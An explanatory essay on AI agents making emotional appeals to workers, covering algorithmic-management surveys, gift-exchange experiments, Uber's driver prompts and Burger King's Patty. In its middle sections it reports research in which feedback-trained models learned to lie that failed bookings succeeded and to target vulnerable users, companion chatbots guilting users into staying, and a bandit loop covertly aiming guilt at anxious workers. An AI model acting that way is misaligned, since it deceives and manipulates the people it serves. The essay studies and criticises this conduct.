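# Emotional appeals by AI agents at work and the line into manipulation of workers

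## What is an emotional appeal when an AI makes it at work?

An emotional appeal is a message meant to change what someone does by changing how they feel. People have always made such appeals at work. A supervisor might praise a tired crew before asking for another hour, or let them know she is disappointed. AI agents, which some employers now use, can make emotional appeals too. An AI agent is software built on a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and messages. An insurer might give an agent the goal of clearing a backlog of claims. The agent can do some of that work alone but needs people for the rest, and it can message them through a chat window.

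A message from an AI can be meant to affect a worker's feelings whether or not the software intends anything. The employer may have instructed it to be encouraging when output drops, or the developer may have trained the model to reply warmly. A vendor may also have tried several wordings and kept the one after which workers closed more cases, without asking why it worked. In each case, a person or a selection process chose the message for its effect on feelings and conduct, which is enough to make it an emotional appeal.

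Simulated rapport differs from an emotional appeal, though the two often overlap. It is software's expression of closeness, care or shared feeling, whether or not anything is felt. An assistant that asks about a worker's sick daughter every morning simulates rapport, even on days when it doesn't prompt the worker to do anything. A red countdown clock appeals to anxiety without simulating rapport.

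Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Official definitions differ on whether it has to involve AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre counts any computer-programmed procedure that coordinates labour, with or without AI. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, define it as the use of AI to automate managerial functions partly or fully. The broader definition is more useful, since scheduling software without AI can still set a worker's hours. Under that definition, algorithmic management and AI agents overlap only partly, because much algorithmic management involves no AI agent and many AI agents don't manage anyone. Algorithmic management already includes influencing workers. The European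 Parliament's 2025 resolution of the same title, which followed the study, lists "nudging" and directing workers among its typical uses, alongside scheduling, evaluation and dismissal.

### Co-worker, coach, manager

An agent can have three different relationships with the person it writes to. One is that of a co-worker with its own share of the work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented finance department with an agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and gets monthly performance reviews. When an invoice comes in, the agent extracts the vendor, amount and due date, looks for the matching purchase order, and drafts a short approval memo that lists any discrepancies. It can ask the person who submitted the invoice for missing documents and schedule routine payments, but a human manager has to sign off before any money leaves. So the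 agent has no authority over anyone, but it regularly has to ask people for things.

A coach gives a worker feedback on how she works and suggests what to do differently, without any power to reward or punish. A manager has that power. It hands out tasks, rates performance, or has a say in pay and discipline. (An AI-run shop in San Francisco is a case of the last kind, for a later section.)

These roles are easy to confuse with the levels of a scale that De Micheli and colleagues use to measure how much decision-making has shifted from humans to software. At the low end, software shows performance figures on a dashboard and a manager interprets them. In the middle, it proposes a shift plan and a manager approves it. At the top, it allocates tasks or evaluates people with little or no human involvement. De Micheli and colleagues find that most of today's systems are in the lower two levels,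 but that work often intensifies even where a human keeps oversight.

In practice, an AI's role can be hard to identify. Suppose an AI coach's feedback also feeds a dashboard that the worker's boss reads before deciding on contract renewals. The software has no formal authority, but the worker would be sensible to treat it as if it had. She may also not know about the dashboard. Many managers believe their employees are aware of these tools, but surveys of workers suggest otherwise. A tool's intended purpose doesn't determine its role either. De Micheli and colleagues note that even WhatsApp, which wasn't built for managing staff, can put strong pressure on workers.

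### Four messages to a claims handler

Take a claims handler at an insurer, on a temporary contract, whose assistant sorts incoming files, drafts letters and keeps count of the claims she closes. Near the end of a shift it sends her one of these invented messages:

- **A:** "You closed 42 claims today, six above your average." This is true.
- **B:** "I'm proud of you and I'd hate for us to miss the target."
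- **C:** "Your team will have to cover for you if you log off now." This is false.
- **D:** Message B, word for word, but sent only when the software infers that she fears losing her contract.

Message A may be an emotional appeal even though it contains no emotional words and she can check the number against her own list. If the assistant sends the tally every evening, good or bad, it is just keeping a record. But if it sends the tally only on days when she beats her average, somebody has chosen the good days, presumably because pride keeps people going. The text is the same either way, so to tell the difference she would need to remember the evenings when no message came.

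In B, "I'm proud of you" reports a feeling, and no record exists that could confirm or refute it. The word "us" puts the assistant and the claims handler on the same side, sharing a target, although the insurer set the target and only the handler can lose a job over it. B contains no false statement about claims, colleagues or consequences, but whether it contains one about the assistant depends on whether the software feels anything.

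C doesn't use the first person. It makes an ordinary factual claim about what will happen to her colleagues, and it works through guilt. The claim is untrue, and she could find that out by asking the team. It would be untrue in the same way if a human team leader sent it.

Neither she nor a colleague could detect D by reading the message, because every word of it is also in B. D differs in the rule that decides who gets the message and when. That rule needs emotion recognition, which means inferring a person's feelings from data such as face, voice, typing or text. EU law defines the term more narrowly, limiting it to biometric data. If she doesn't know about the rule, D is covert emotional steering, the practice of choosing messages for their effect on a worker's feelings and conduct without the worker knowing. Someone would have to see the rule, or compare what different workers received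 on different days, to detect it.

The sender's role also matters. "I'd hate for us to miss the target" means something different to her when it comes from a system whose ratings decide whether she keeps her contract than when it comes from an assistant with no say over it. Philosophers have rival accounts of manipulation, and which of the four messages manipulate her, if any, depends on which account is correct.

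### How common such systems are

Two figures of about 42 per cent are in circulation, and they measure different things.

The first comes from a Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey, which the Commission published in October 2026. Among small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU, 42 per cent already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). The 42 per cent includes firms whose only AI is a chatbot for customers. Customer service is the most common use, at 47 per cent, followed by monitoring performance and productivity at 36 per cent and by logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30 per cent. EUbusiness describes the 36 per cent as a share of all the companies interviewed, whereas The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*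 (2026) gives these figures as shares of the companies that use the tools. The second reading must be right, because 47 per cent of all companies can't use the tools for customer service if only 42 per cent use them at all. On that reading, about 15 per cent of the surveyed companies monitor performance this way. Most users described their use as limited and experimental, 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and 49 per cent do not trust such systems for decisions about staff.

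The second figure is De Micheli and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic management affects 42.3 per cent of workers in the EU, based on the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024. This estimate looks unreliable. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a later analysis by Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, reports that 19 per cent of employees say a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent say one allocates their tasks, and 10 per cent say one determines their hours. These shares total 47 per cent, so reaching 42.3 per cent would require little overlap between the groups, and surely many employees belong to more than one. Eurofound's lower figures are safer to quote, though the earlier study's reliance on early access to the data may explain some of the gap.

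Other surveys widen the range of estimates. A study for the Commission, reported by Euronews (2025), found that a quarter of European workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) drew on telephone interviews with 70,316 people and found more than twice as many workers whose hours were set automatically as Eurofound did.

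| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Eurobarometer, published October 2026 | EU small, medium and mid-cap firms | Firms using AI or algorithmic management | 42% | EUbusiness |
| European Working Conditions Survey 2024 | EU workers | Workers under algorithmic management | 42.3% | De Micheli and colleagues |
| Same survey, later analysis | EU employees | Employees whose performance a program monitors | 19% | Eurofound |
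| Special Eurobarometer 2024 | EU workers | Workers reporting algorithmic management at their workplace | 51.3% | De Micheli and colleagues |
| EU-OSHA enterprise survey 2024 | EU firms | Firms using algorithmic management | 14.5% | De Micheli and colleagues |
| OECD employer survey 2024 | Firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Firms using at least one tool | 79% | De Micheli and colleagues |
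| AIM-WORK 2024–25 | EU workers | Workers with automatically allocated working time | 24% | Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues |

Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. The Working Conditions Survey asks workers about "a computer programme" that monitors them, while the OECD asks firms about software that partly or fully automates monitoring, which is a much broader category. A firm can also own a tool that affects only a few of its staff. But wording can't explain all of the spread, because the countries also rank differently across surveys. Denmark has the highest share in the Working Conditions Survey, at about 70 per cent, but falls below the EU average in the 2024 Eurobarometer.

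None of these figures measures emotional appeals. The closest is De Micheli and colleagues' estimate that 6 per cent of EU firms use software to monitor the content and tone of conversations or emails, but that covers reading workers' messages, not writing to them. Eurofound finds that employees under algorithmic management report higher emotional demands in their jobs, but this correlation could easily reflect the kinds of jobs where firms use the software.

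### Calling software an employee

For AI agents in particular, the best figure comes from a survey by Wiles and colleagues, which asked 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States, how their organisations treat AI. Twenty-three per cent said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts, and 31 per cent said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. The researchers recruited through a professional network, and listing agents on the chart was more common in large firms, so the 23 per cent is a share of these managers, not of companies. A place on the chart also doesn't imply that an agent has power over people.

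Managers whose leaders talked about AI in these terms were more optimistic about it, but they also worried more about their own jobs and had less trust in how their company would use it. Again, this is only a correlation. To test whether the label itself has an effect, Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment on the same managers, 813 of whom were included in the analysis. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but one group read that an AI tool had drafted them, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's chart, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee.

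The label made no detectable difference to the main outcomes across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. When the draft came from an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool", these managers' accuracy score, which combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct, fell by about 7 points from a base of 44, or 16 per cent. They asked for an additional review 44 per cent more often, even though a needless request cost them money. Asking was often the right decision, given how many errors they had missed. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. The "human employee" label produced no comparable drop in accuracy, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the drop.

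The finding is plausible but needs replication. If 23 per cent of the 813 participants had AI agents on their organisation chart, the striking results rest on fewer than 200 people divided among three groups, and the shifts in responsibility are statistically weaker than the other results. Wiles and colleagues could randomise the label but not the kind of firm a manager works for. They checked whether firm size, industry or the managers' own use of AI would produce the same pattern, and none did.

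The experiment also differs from the claims handler's case, because the managers were supervising ALEX-3, which sent them no messages. In both cases, though, a label can change how people deal with identical work once their employer has made the label believable, and some of the responsibility then shifts to a system that nobody can discipline or sue. One manager told the researchers, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." If a claims handler found out that message C was false and went to a supervisor who thought like that, the handler would have trouble finding anyone to answer for it.

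## How can software turn rapport into effort?

The claims handler's assistant could start sending message B, the one about being proud of her and hating to miss the target, without anyone deciding that it should. It would need a record of what she does, a stock of possible messages and a number to increase. It could then run a loop, trying different messages, recording what she does after each one and repeating those that raise the number.

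The loop begins with data the assistant already has. It logs each claim she opens and closes, and it stores everything she types to it. If she takes calls, it may also have audio of her voice. The software uses these data to estimate her state, such as whether she is tired, behind her usual pace or worried about her contract. The estimate doesn't have to name an emotion. "Forty minutes since the last closed claim, short replies, eleven days to renewal" would be enough, and a model might store it only as a row of numbers. The software then sends a message or stays silent, and counts the claims she closes over the next hour. It updates its record of how well that choice works on people in that state, and starts again.

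The rule for picking a message fits on one line:

> choose the message m that maximises E[Y | x, m]

Here x is the worker's estimated state, Y is the output the employer has asked for, and E[Y | x, m] is the expected average output when the software sends message m to someone in state x. These averages are unknown at the start, so the software must sometimes try a message that looks second best to learn its effect. Engineers call this a contextual bandit problem, and websites have long used the same method to choose headlines and adverts.

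This rule does not distinguish encouragement from guilt. A message matters only through its effect on Y, so a true compliment and a false warning about colleagues rank equally if they produce the same number of closed claims. If honest praise works best in every state, the software will send honest praise. A developer can ban certain messages or subtract a penalty for them, but somebody then has to decide which messages to ban or penalise and find a way to recognise them.

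When the rule works well, it produces message D, which has the same words as B but goes out only when the handler fears losing her contract. If B raises output only among people worried about their jobs, the loop will learn to send it only to them, even if nobody programs it to target anxious people.

### What the output count leaves out

An example with invented numbers shows how guilt messages can lose an employer money. Suppose they lead the claims handler to complete two extra tasks a day. Over 220 working days, that is 440 tasks, which earn the insurer an extra $1,320 at a margin of $3 each. Suppose the messages also raise her chance of quitting within the year by 6 percentage points, and replacing her would cost $25,000 in recruitment, training and slow first months. The expected cost is 0.06 × $25,000, or $1,500, so the insurer's expected net loss is $180 a year.

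The software would carry on regardless, because Y counts tasks per hour or per day. A resignation comes months later and appears in the data as a series that stops, not as a bad score. A rise in resignations is also much harder to detect than a gain in output. If a worker's daily count typically varies by about six tasks and the software sends guilt messages on randomly chosen days, it needs roughly 300 worker-days to establish a gain of two tasks. A team of thirty supplies that in two weeks. The insurer would have to follow about 1,500 workers for a year to establish that quitting has risen from 20 to 26 per cent.

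An insurer that knew all this could make the software count the cost of resignations. Spread over the year, the expected cost of losing her is $6.82 a day, more than the $6 gain, so the guilt messages would stop. But if replacing her costs less than $22,000, the messages still make money. At $15,000, the expected cost falls to $900 a year and the insurer comes out $420 ahead, so even a perfectly far-sighted system would keep sending them.

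In both cases, the handler does 440 more tasks for the same pay, feels worse while doing them, and is more likely to quit a job she would otherwise have kept. So the learner's short horizon explains only part of the problem. The rest comes from the choice of Y, which measures only what the firm gets.

### Gifts and thanks from human employers

The example assumes that a message can change output. The best evidence for this comes from human employers, starting with an idea from the economist George Akerlof. In *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, Akerlof (1982) argued that effort depends on workers' norms about a fair day's work, and that firms can shift those norms by paying more than the market wage. The extra pay is partly a gift, and workers return it as effort. If warmth also counts as a gift, employers could use software to produce unlimited warmth and get more effort in return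 at almost no cost.

An experiment in a German university library suggests that the form of a gift strongly affects how hard people work in return. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2011), in *The Currency of Reciprocity*, hired people for three hours at €12 an hour to catalogue books, and surprised some of them with a gift. An extra €7 in cash raised output by about 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. A gift-wrapped thermos bottle worth €7 raised it by about 25 per cent. The workers didn't particularly want a thermos, since 18 out of 22 people in another group took the cash when given the choice. That group still produced about 25 per cent more than people who got no gift. When the employer folded the money into a paper shirt, output rose by 30 per cent. Kube and colleagues conclude that workers repay the time and trouble the employer has visibly taken.

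These groups were small, with 15 people in the main thermos group and 18 in the origami group, and larger experiments have given the idea less support. DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, had 446 workers stuff envelopes for charities and a grocery store. Neither doubled pay for a batch nor a wrapped thermos had a detectable effect on speed. A piece rate of 20 cents an envelope raised output by only 12 per cent, so speed hardly responded to money either.

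In their next experiment, the employer asked 300 workers who had finished and been paid for a two-hour job whether they would help for up to another hour, unpaid. Those who had received nothing extra gave 2.5 minutes on average. A thermos added about 4 minutes, $15 in cash added between 5 and 6, and a thermos given before the job began added nearly 7. Workers offered 50 cents a minute stayed about 30 minutes in total. Gifts from an employer therefore seem to make workers stay a few minutes longer, but not work faster. If that carries over to software, the end of the shift deserves the most attention.

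The effect of a gift can also wear off. In *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) gave unexpected pay rises to people entering library data and to door-to-door fundraisers. Their effort was considerably higher for the first few hours, then no different from that of workers who got no rise. With the same budget, the employer would have got more work by paying the market wage. Software with a learning loop might handle this better than a human manager, since it can detect when a message has stopped working and switch to another.

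Thanks are closer to what an AI agent can offer, and Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2013), in *Employee Recognition and Performance*, start from a simple model of them. A worker's satisfaction is her pay, plus βe for the intrinsic rewards of effort e, plus γae for returning the employer's recognition a, minus the cost of effort, e²/2. The effort that maximises this is

> e = β + γa

where γ is the strength of her urge to reciprocate. More recognition means more effort, and someone who gets no recognition doesn't change what she does.

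In an experiment on thanking workers, researchers hired students for three hours of data entry, eight to a room, and after two hours handed out thank-you cards signed by the head of the institute. Depending on the session, cards went to everyone, the best three performers, only the best performer, or nobody. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the published results, output rose by about 5.2 per cent when everyone got a card, 7.3 per cent when three did and 5.6 per cent when one did. But when three got cards, output rose by more than 10 per cent among the students who didn't get one and by only 3.3 per cent among those who did.

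The simple formula can't account for that. Bradler and colleagues think that reciprocity explains part of it and conformity the rest. In their view, people who didn't get a card learned that they were behind the others in the room and wanted to catch up. An assistant that congratulates three of the claims handler's colleagues in a team channel might therefore increase her effort more than one that praises her, and a search for emotional language in the messages addressed to her would find nothing.

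Adam Grant and Francesca Gino reported in a well-known 2010 paper that expressions of gratitude made people more helpful, but this study needs more care because Gino later faced accusations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other work. According to the paper's entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in joint papers, she ran two of the four experiments and took no part in collecting data for the other two. The doubt therefore doesn't extend to the whole paper, and the case for thanks doesn't depend on this paper.

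### Do the same feelings work on software's behalf?

If workers repay time and trouble with effort, as gift exchange suggests, a compliment that took nobody any time or trouble should earn little effort in return, at least from a worker who knows it came from software. Experiments with AI evaluators, covered in a later section, test this prediction more directly. An AI agent can avoid the problem by passing on a human's thanks or by appearing to be human.

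How human an AI agent appears seems to matter. Many Co-Authors summarises a 2023 experiment by Namkoong and colleagues in which thanks from an AI chatbot with a human identity cue made people more willing to donate to charity, partly because they felt valued. Without the cue, feeling valued no longer explained the effect, though feeling capable still did. Willingness to donate is, however, quite different from closing claims.

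People can also be polite to software even when they know it doesn't need politeness. The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners and often earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Human coders read the replies.

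On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving (43 per cent in the abstract of an earlier version). The share was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation, used none, so a chatbot can be friendly without these tactics.

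De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
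| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Needy plea ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Hint of something left to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained why the unfinished hint kept people talking. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not for extra time, as people wrote back only briefly to complain. Guilt explained none of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues had thought this likely, because guilt usually needs an established relationship and people had spent only 15 minutes with Jessie.

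They also read 250 conversations in which the person had replied to one of the tactics. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. One person offered to come back after eight that evening after the bot described grabbing them by the arm.

The table also shows the worked example's problem in real data. A loop that scored replies only by how many seconds they kept people in the app would rank the arm-grabbing reply second best, although it most made people want to abandon the app. The reply that hinted at something left to say held people longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit, so firms have less reason to correct themselves in that case.

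The experiment shows that a single sentence at the moment of leaving can delay people who don't enjoy it and say so. It can't show that such messages would get more work out of anybody, because the participants were instructed to say goodbye, they could stay at most ten minutes, and chatting isn't labour. DellaVigna and colleagues found that human gifts also had an effect at roughly the moment of leaving, and ride-hailing companies have sent drivers prompts to keep going at about the same point.

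### Guilt without instructions

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companies wrote these tactics into their apps or the models learned them in training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes how a language model could come to manipulate people without being told to. It could imitate manipulative text from the internet, use manipulation because it helps reach some other goal, or learn it from training on human approval, which rewards whatever wins approval.

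Training on user approval is the best-tested of these. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. Its developer had already trained it to be safe. In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

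In another setting, closer to message D, the model talked to users about their personal problems. Only users whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent gave a thumbs up when it encouraged harmful habits. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

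Williams and colleagues used simulated users and concede that the feedback from them doesn't represent most real people. They argue that it only has to resemble feedback from a small minority, because the model finds that minority by itself. That seems right, and it matters more at work than elsewhere, since an employer's logs contain far more about a person than a few lines of background. Williams and colleagues also point out that current training methods maximise short-term outcomes, which means that a later consequence like the claims handler's resignation isn't counted.

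Other kinds of score have a similar effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models tuned to win sales, votes or online engagement adopt misaligned strategies because those strategies raise approval. It also notes that OpenAI's tuning service had strict safeguards for election-related uses but nothing comparable for sales or social media.

A model may use emotional appeals without further training if its instructions contain a target. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models helped people shop for books, some of them sponsored. Models told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They rarely lied outright, but they often described the other books flatly or added warnings, which a shopper would struggle to notice. When models were not told to persuade, the difference in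 language was close to zero. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, in 8.8 per cent of responses even when nobody had explicitly told the model to use them.

The near-zero result is partly reassuring because it suggests that an assistant whose only job is to sort files won't start pleading with the claims handler unprompted. But employers buy these systems to improve some metric, and "help the team reach 45 claims a day" is the kind of aim that made the difference in the bookshop. None of these experiments involved employees, so it is still unclear how often such a target would lead an assistant to put emotional pressure on workers.

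### Closing the app and leaving the job

Unlike a companion-app user, who can delete a chatbot she finds clingy, the claims handler can't delete her assistant without giving up her job, so her anger has fewer ways to show. She may close two more claims while furious, which the loop will record as a success.

She is also less free to ignore a message than a companion app user is. An employee is expected to pay attention to what comes through her employer's system, and she may not know whether her reply goes on her record. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of how workers experience AI in different roles, found that where AI systems managed people, workers were expected to follow the systems' outputs and described those outputs as presumed correct. Workers also had less contact with other people. One said, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers." A manager or coworker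 could have told the claims handler that nobody would have to cover for her if she logged off.

Guilt may also be stronger at work than in a 15-minute chat with Jessie. The claims handler has known her colleagues for months and can let them down in a way she can't let down a chatbot, so an assistant that mentions them can use a bond that already exists. But she will hear from the assistant every day, and "I'm proud of you" could well have no effect by the fortieth time, just as Gneezy and List's pay rises stopped increasing effort after a few hours. The experiments above are too short to show which effect is stronger.

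The firm also gains more from guilt when workers can't easily leave. The 6-point rise in quitting assumed that the claims handler could find another job. If she has few alternatives, the same messages might raise her chance of quitting by only 2 points. That would cost the insurer $500, even at the higher replacement cost, and leave it $820 ahead. Guilt is therefore most profitable when the software directs it at the workers least able to leave, and it can easily identify some of them from personnel files, which show whose temporary contracts are close to renewal.

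## How do existing systems steer workers' effort and read their emotions?

Ride-hailing companies were trying to keep drivers working a little longer well before language models could write their messages. Uber is the best-documented case. In the mid-2010s, its drivers rarely met anyone from the company after recruitment. An app sent them jobs, passengers rated them, and almost all other communication came by email or text.

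### Prompts to keep driving

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied five online forums for Uber drivers over nine months, collected about 1,350 posts, emails and other items, and interviewed seven drivers. Drivers had posted screenshots of a message that appeared when they tried to log off. It asked, "Are you sure you want to go offline?", reported very high demand nearby and urged them not to stop.

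A driver had no easy way to check that report. Uber used surge pricing, which raised fares in areas where passengers outnumbered available cars, and it described these measured shortages in almost the same language as its forecasts of busy evenings. One driver asked why the company had promised the biggest night of the year "when everything is dead". A support representative replied that forecasts from earlier years' data would never be completely accurate. Even during a real surge, a driver who had travelled to a high-fare zone could get a cheaper request from a neighbouring area, because the fare depended on where the passenger was. Forum regulars advised newcomers not to chase the surge.

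Some drivers scoffed at the prompts, and others kept driving, sometimes despite serious fatigue. Rosenblat and Stark's study is good evidence of what Uber sent, but weak evidence of how well it worked. They can't say how many drivers kept going or for how long, and they had no comparison group that logged off without a prompt. They also point out that people who post on forums may hold stronger opinions than other drivers.

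In April 2017, Noam Scheiber described further techniques in a New York Times investigation, *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*. A driver who tried to log off might read that he was $10 short of $330 in earnings. The next trip pays the same whether or not he has reached $330, so the figure only gives him a target he would miss by stopping. Some male managers in Uber's local offices also texted drivers under a woman's name, after finding that more drivers then did what the texts suggested. They were selecting messages by hand in the same way as the loop in the previous section. Lyft, Uber's rival, tested messages encouraging drivers to switch from a quiet weekday morning to a Friday night. Telling drivers what they were losing worked better than telling them what they could gain, but Lyft decided not to use the messages about losses.

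Uber answered that any driver could stop working by tapping a button. Manne (2017) criticised Scheiber's investigation in *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers* and, as the title suggests, saw the tactics as ordinary management rather than tricks. That seems right for a bonus, which changes what a driver earns in the next hour. It fits the $330 prompt less well and the invented woman hardly at all.

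### What the research on control left out

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on software that controls workers and identifies six mechanisms of control, two for each of three things managers do. Uber provides an example of each.

| What the employer does | Mechanism | Example from Uber, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Directs | Recommending | Messages and maps pointing drivers to busy areas |
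| Directs | Restricting | Hiding the destination until the driver accepts the trip |
| Evaluates | Recording | Logging the route of every trip |
| Evaluates | Rating | Passengers' stars, with about 4.6 out of 5 needed to stay on the app |
| Disciplines | Replacing | Removing drivers from the app |
| Disciplines | Rewarding | Hourly pay guarantees for drivers who accept 90 per cent of requests |

These mechanisms can also push workers to stop working. Kellogg and colleagues cite Scheiber's report that Uber pressed drivers to go home when three passengers in a row had felt unsafe.

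All six mechanisms belong to what Kellogg and colleagues call rational control, which appeals to workers' self-interest. Employers also use normative control, or winning workers' "hearts and minds". The review leaves this for future research, which was reasonable in 2020, when workplace software could send a template but couldn't hold a conversation. The "I'm proud of you" message from the claims handler's assistant fits none of the six unless praise counts as a reward. The established research on algorithmic management therefore covers targets, ratings and prompts well but barely covers emotional appeals.

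Some of what these studies observed has since changed. In 2022 Uber began showing many American drivers the fare and destination before they accepted a trip. Elsewhere, monitoring has spread. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reports a survey of people in Europe who work online through platforms. Three quarters experienced constant time tracking, two thirds had their communications monitored and half had their screens watched. *Data Laws at Work*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that automated systems now hire, evaluate, pay and dismiss a growing number of workers with little meaningful human involvement. Ordinary employers use such tools too. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers told the OECD's survey that their firm had at least one, according to IPS Journal's *Transparency is great but have you tried real accountability*.

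### Monitoring and exhaustion

The best European data on how employees fare under such software come from Eurofound's analysis of the 2024 Working Conditions Survey. It links algorithmic management to job strain, which means that a job's demands exceed the resources it gives people to meet them. The link is strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring. Monitoring also stands out because employees in strained jobs whose performance a program monitors report more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family and less engagement than the separate associations for strain and monitoring would predict when added together, though the extra effect is small.

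This correlation can't show that monitoring exhausts employees, because the kind of job may again explain it and exhausted employees may be quicker to notice the software. But in the same survey, strained employees had neither better nor worse outcomes with automated task allocation, and slightly better outcomes with automated scheduling. If computerised jobs were simply worse, all three functions should be linked to worse outcomes. The difference gives some reason to suspect monitoring itself, although monitored jobs may still differ from jobs in which software assigns tasks.

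Ravid and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, which pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found that monitoring raised stress, and they found no evidence that it improved performance. None of this research is specifically about emotional messages or emotion recognition. Eurofound asked in its survey whether a program monitors performance, so an employee would answer "yes" whether the program counted her closed files or scored her tone of voice.

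### Emotional labour and how software scores it

Many jobs require people to show feelings they may not have. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour. Her best-known example is the flight attendant, who has to stay warm towards a rude passenger because the airline sells that warmth as part of its service. She can do it by surface acting, which changes only what she shows, or by deep acting, which means trying to feel what the job requires, perhaps by imagining that the passenger is frightened of flying.

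Rosenblat and Stark describe Uber drivers offering passengers bottled water and phone chargers, and trying to judge from passengers' manner whether they wanted to talk. Taxi drivers have long done this for tips, but Uber discouraged tipping at the time, so its drivers did it for ratings. They could lose access to the app if their ratings fell too low.

A passenger's star rating is a crude measure of a driver's emotional labour, and software can measure such labour in more detail. The simplest method turns speech into text and searches for phrases such as "thank you". A language model can also grade the transcript against written criteria, such as whether the worker acknowledged that the caller was upset. Other systems analyse the sound itself. They measure pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and pass these to a model trained on thousands of clips that listeners have labelled "angry", "calm"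 and so on. The software then averages its results over a call, a shift or a month, and shows the average on a dashboard.

A phrase counter records what a worker said, and a voice model estimates how she would sound to a listener. Neither shows what she feels, since the skill of emotional labour lies in sounding calm when one isn't. Emotion recognition has to infer her feelings, but scoring emotional labour doesn't require this, and much of the software now used at work may not do it.

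### Burger King's Patty

In February 2026 Burger King was testing a voice assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that employees hear Patty through their headsets and can ask it how to make a menu item. Patty tells the manager when the drink machine runs low. It can also detect when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and pass this on to managers. Burger King said of this feature, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts."

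Press accounts disagree about how the scoring works. According to Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI*, the software scores each interaction for politeness, and managers can compare that score with speed and order accuracy. The Jerusalem Post describes a "friendliness" assessment for the whole location, which the company presents as a coaching aid.

Both accounts could be true, since a restaurant's score may well be an average over interactions. But an average would protect individual workers less than it seems to. The Jerusalem Post also reports that the platform takes in employee schedules. If one person takes the drive-through orders on a Tuesday evening, anyone with that evening's scores and the schedule can work out how the software rated her politeness. The company's statement describes how it intends to use the data, but doesn't rule out a franchise owner with a grudge using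 it against a worker.

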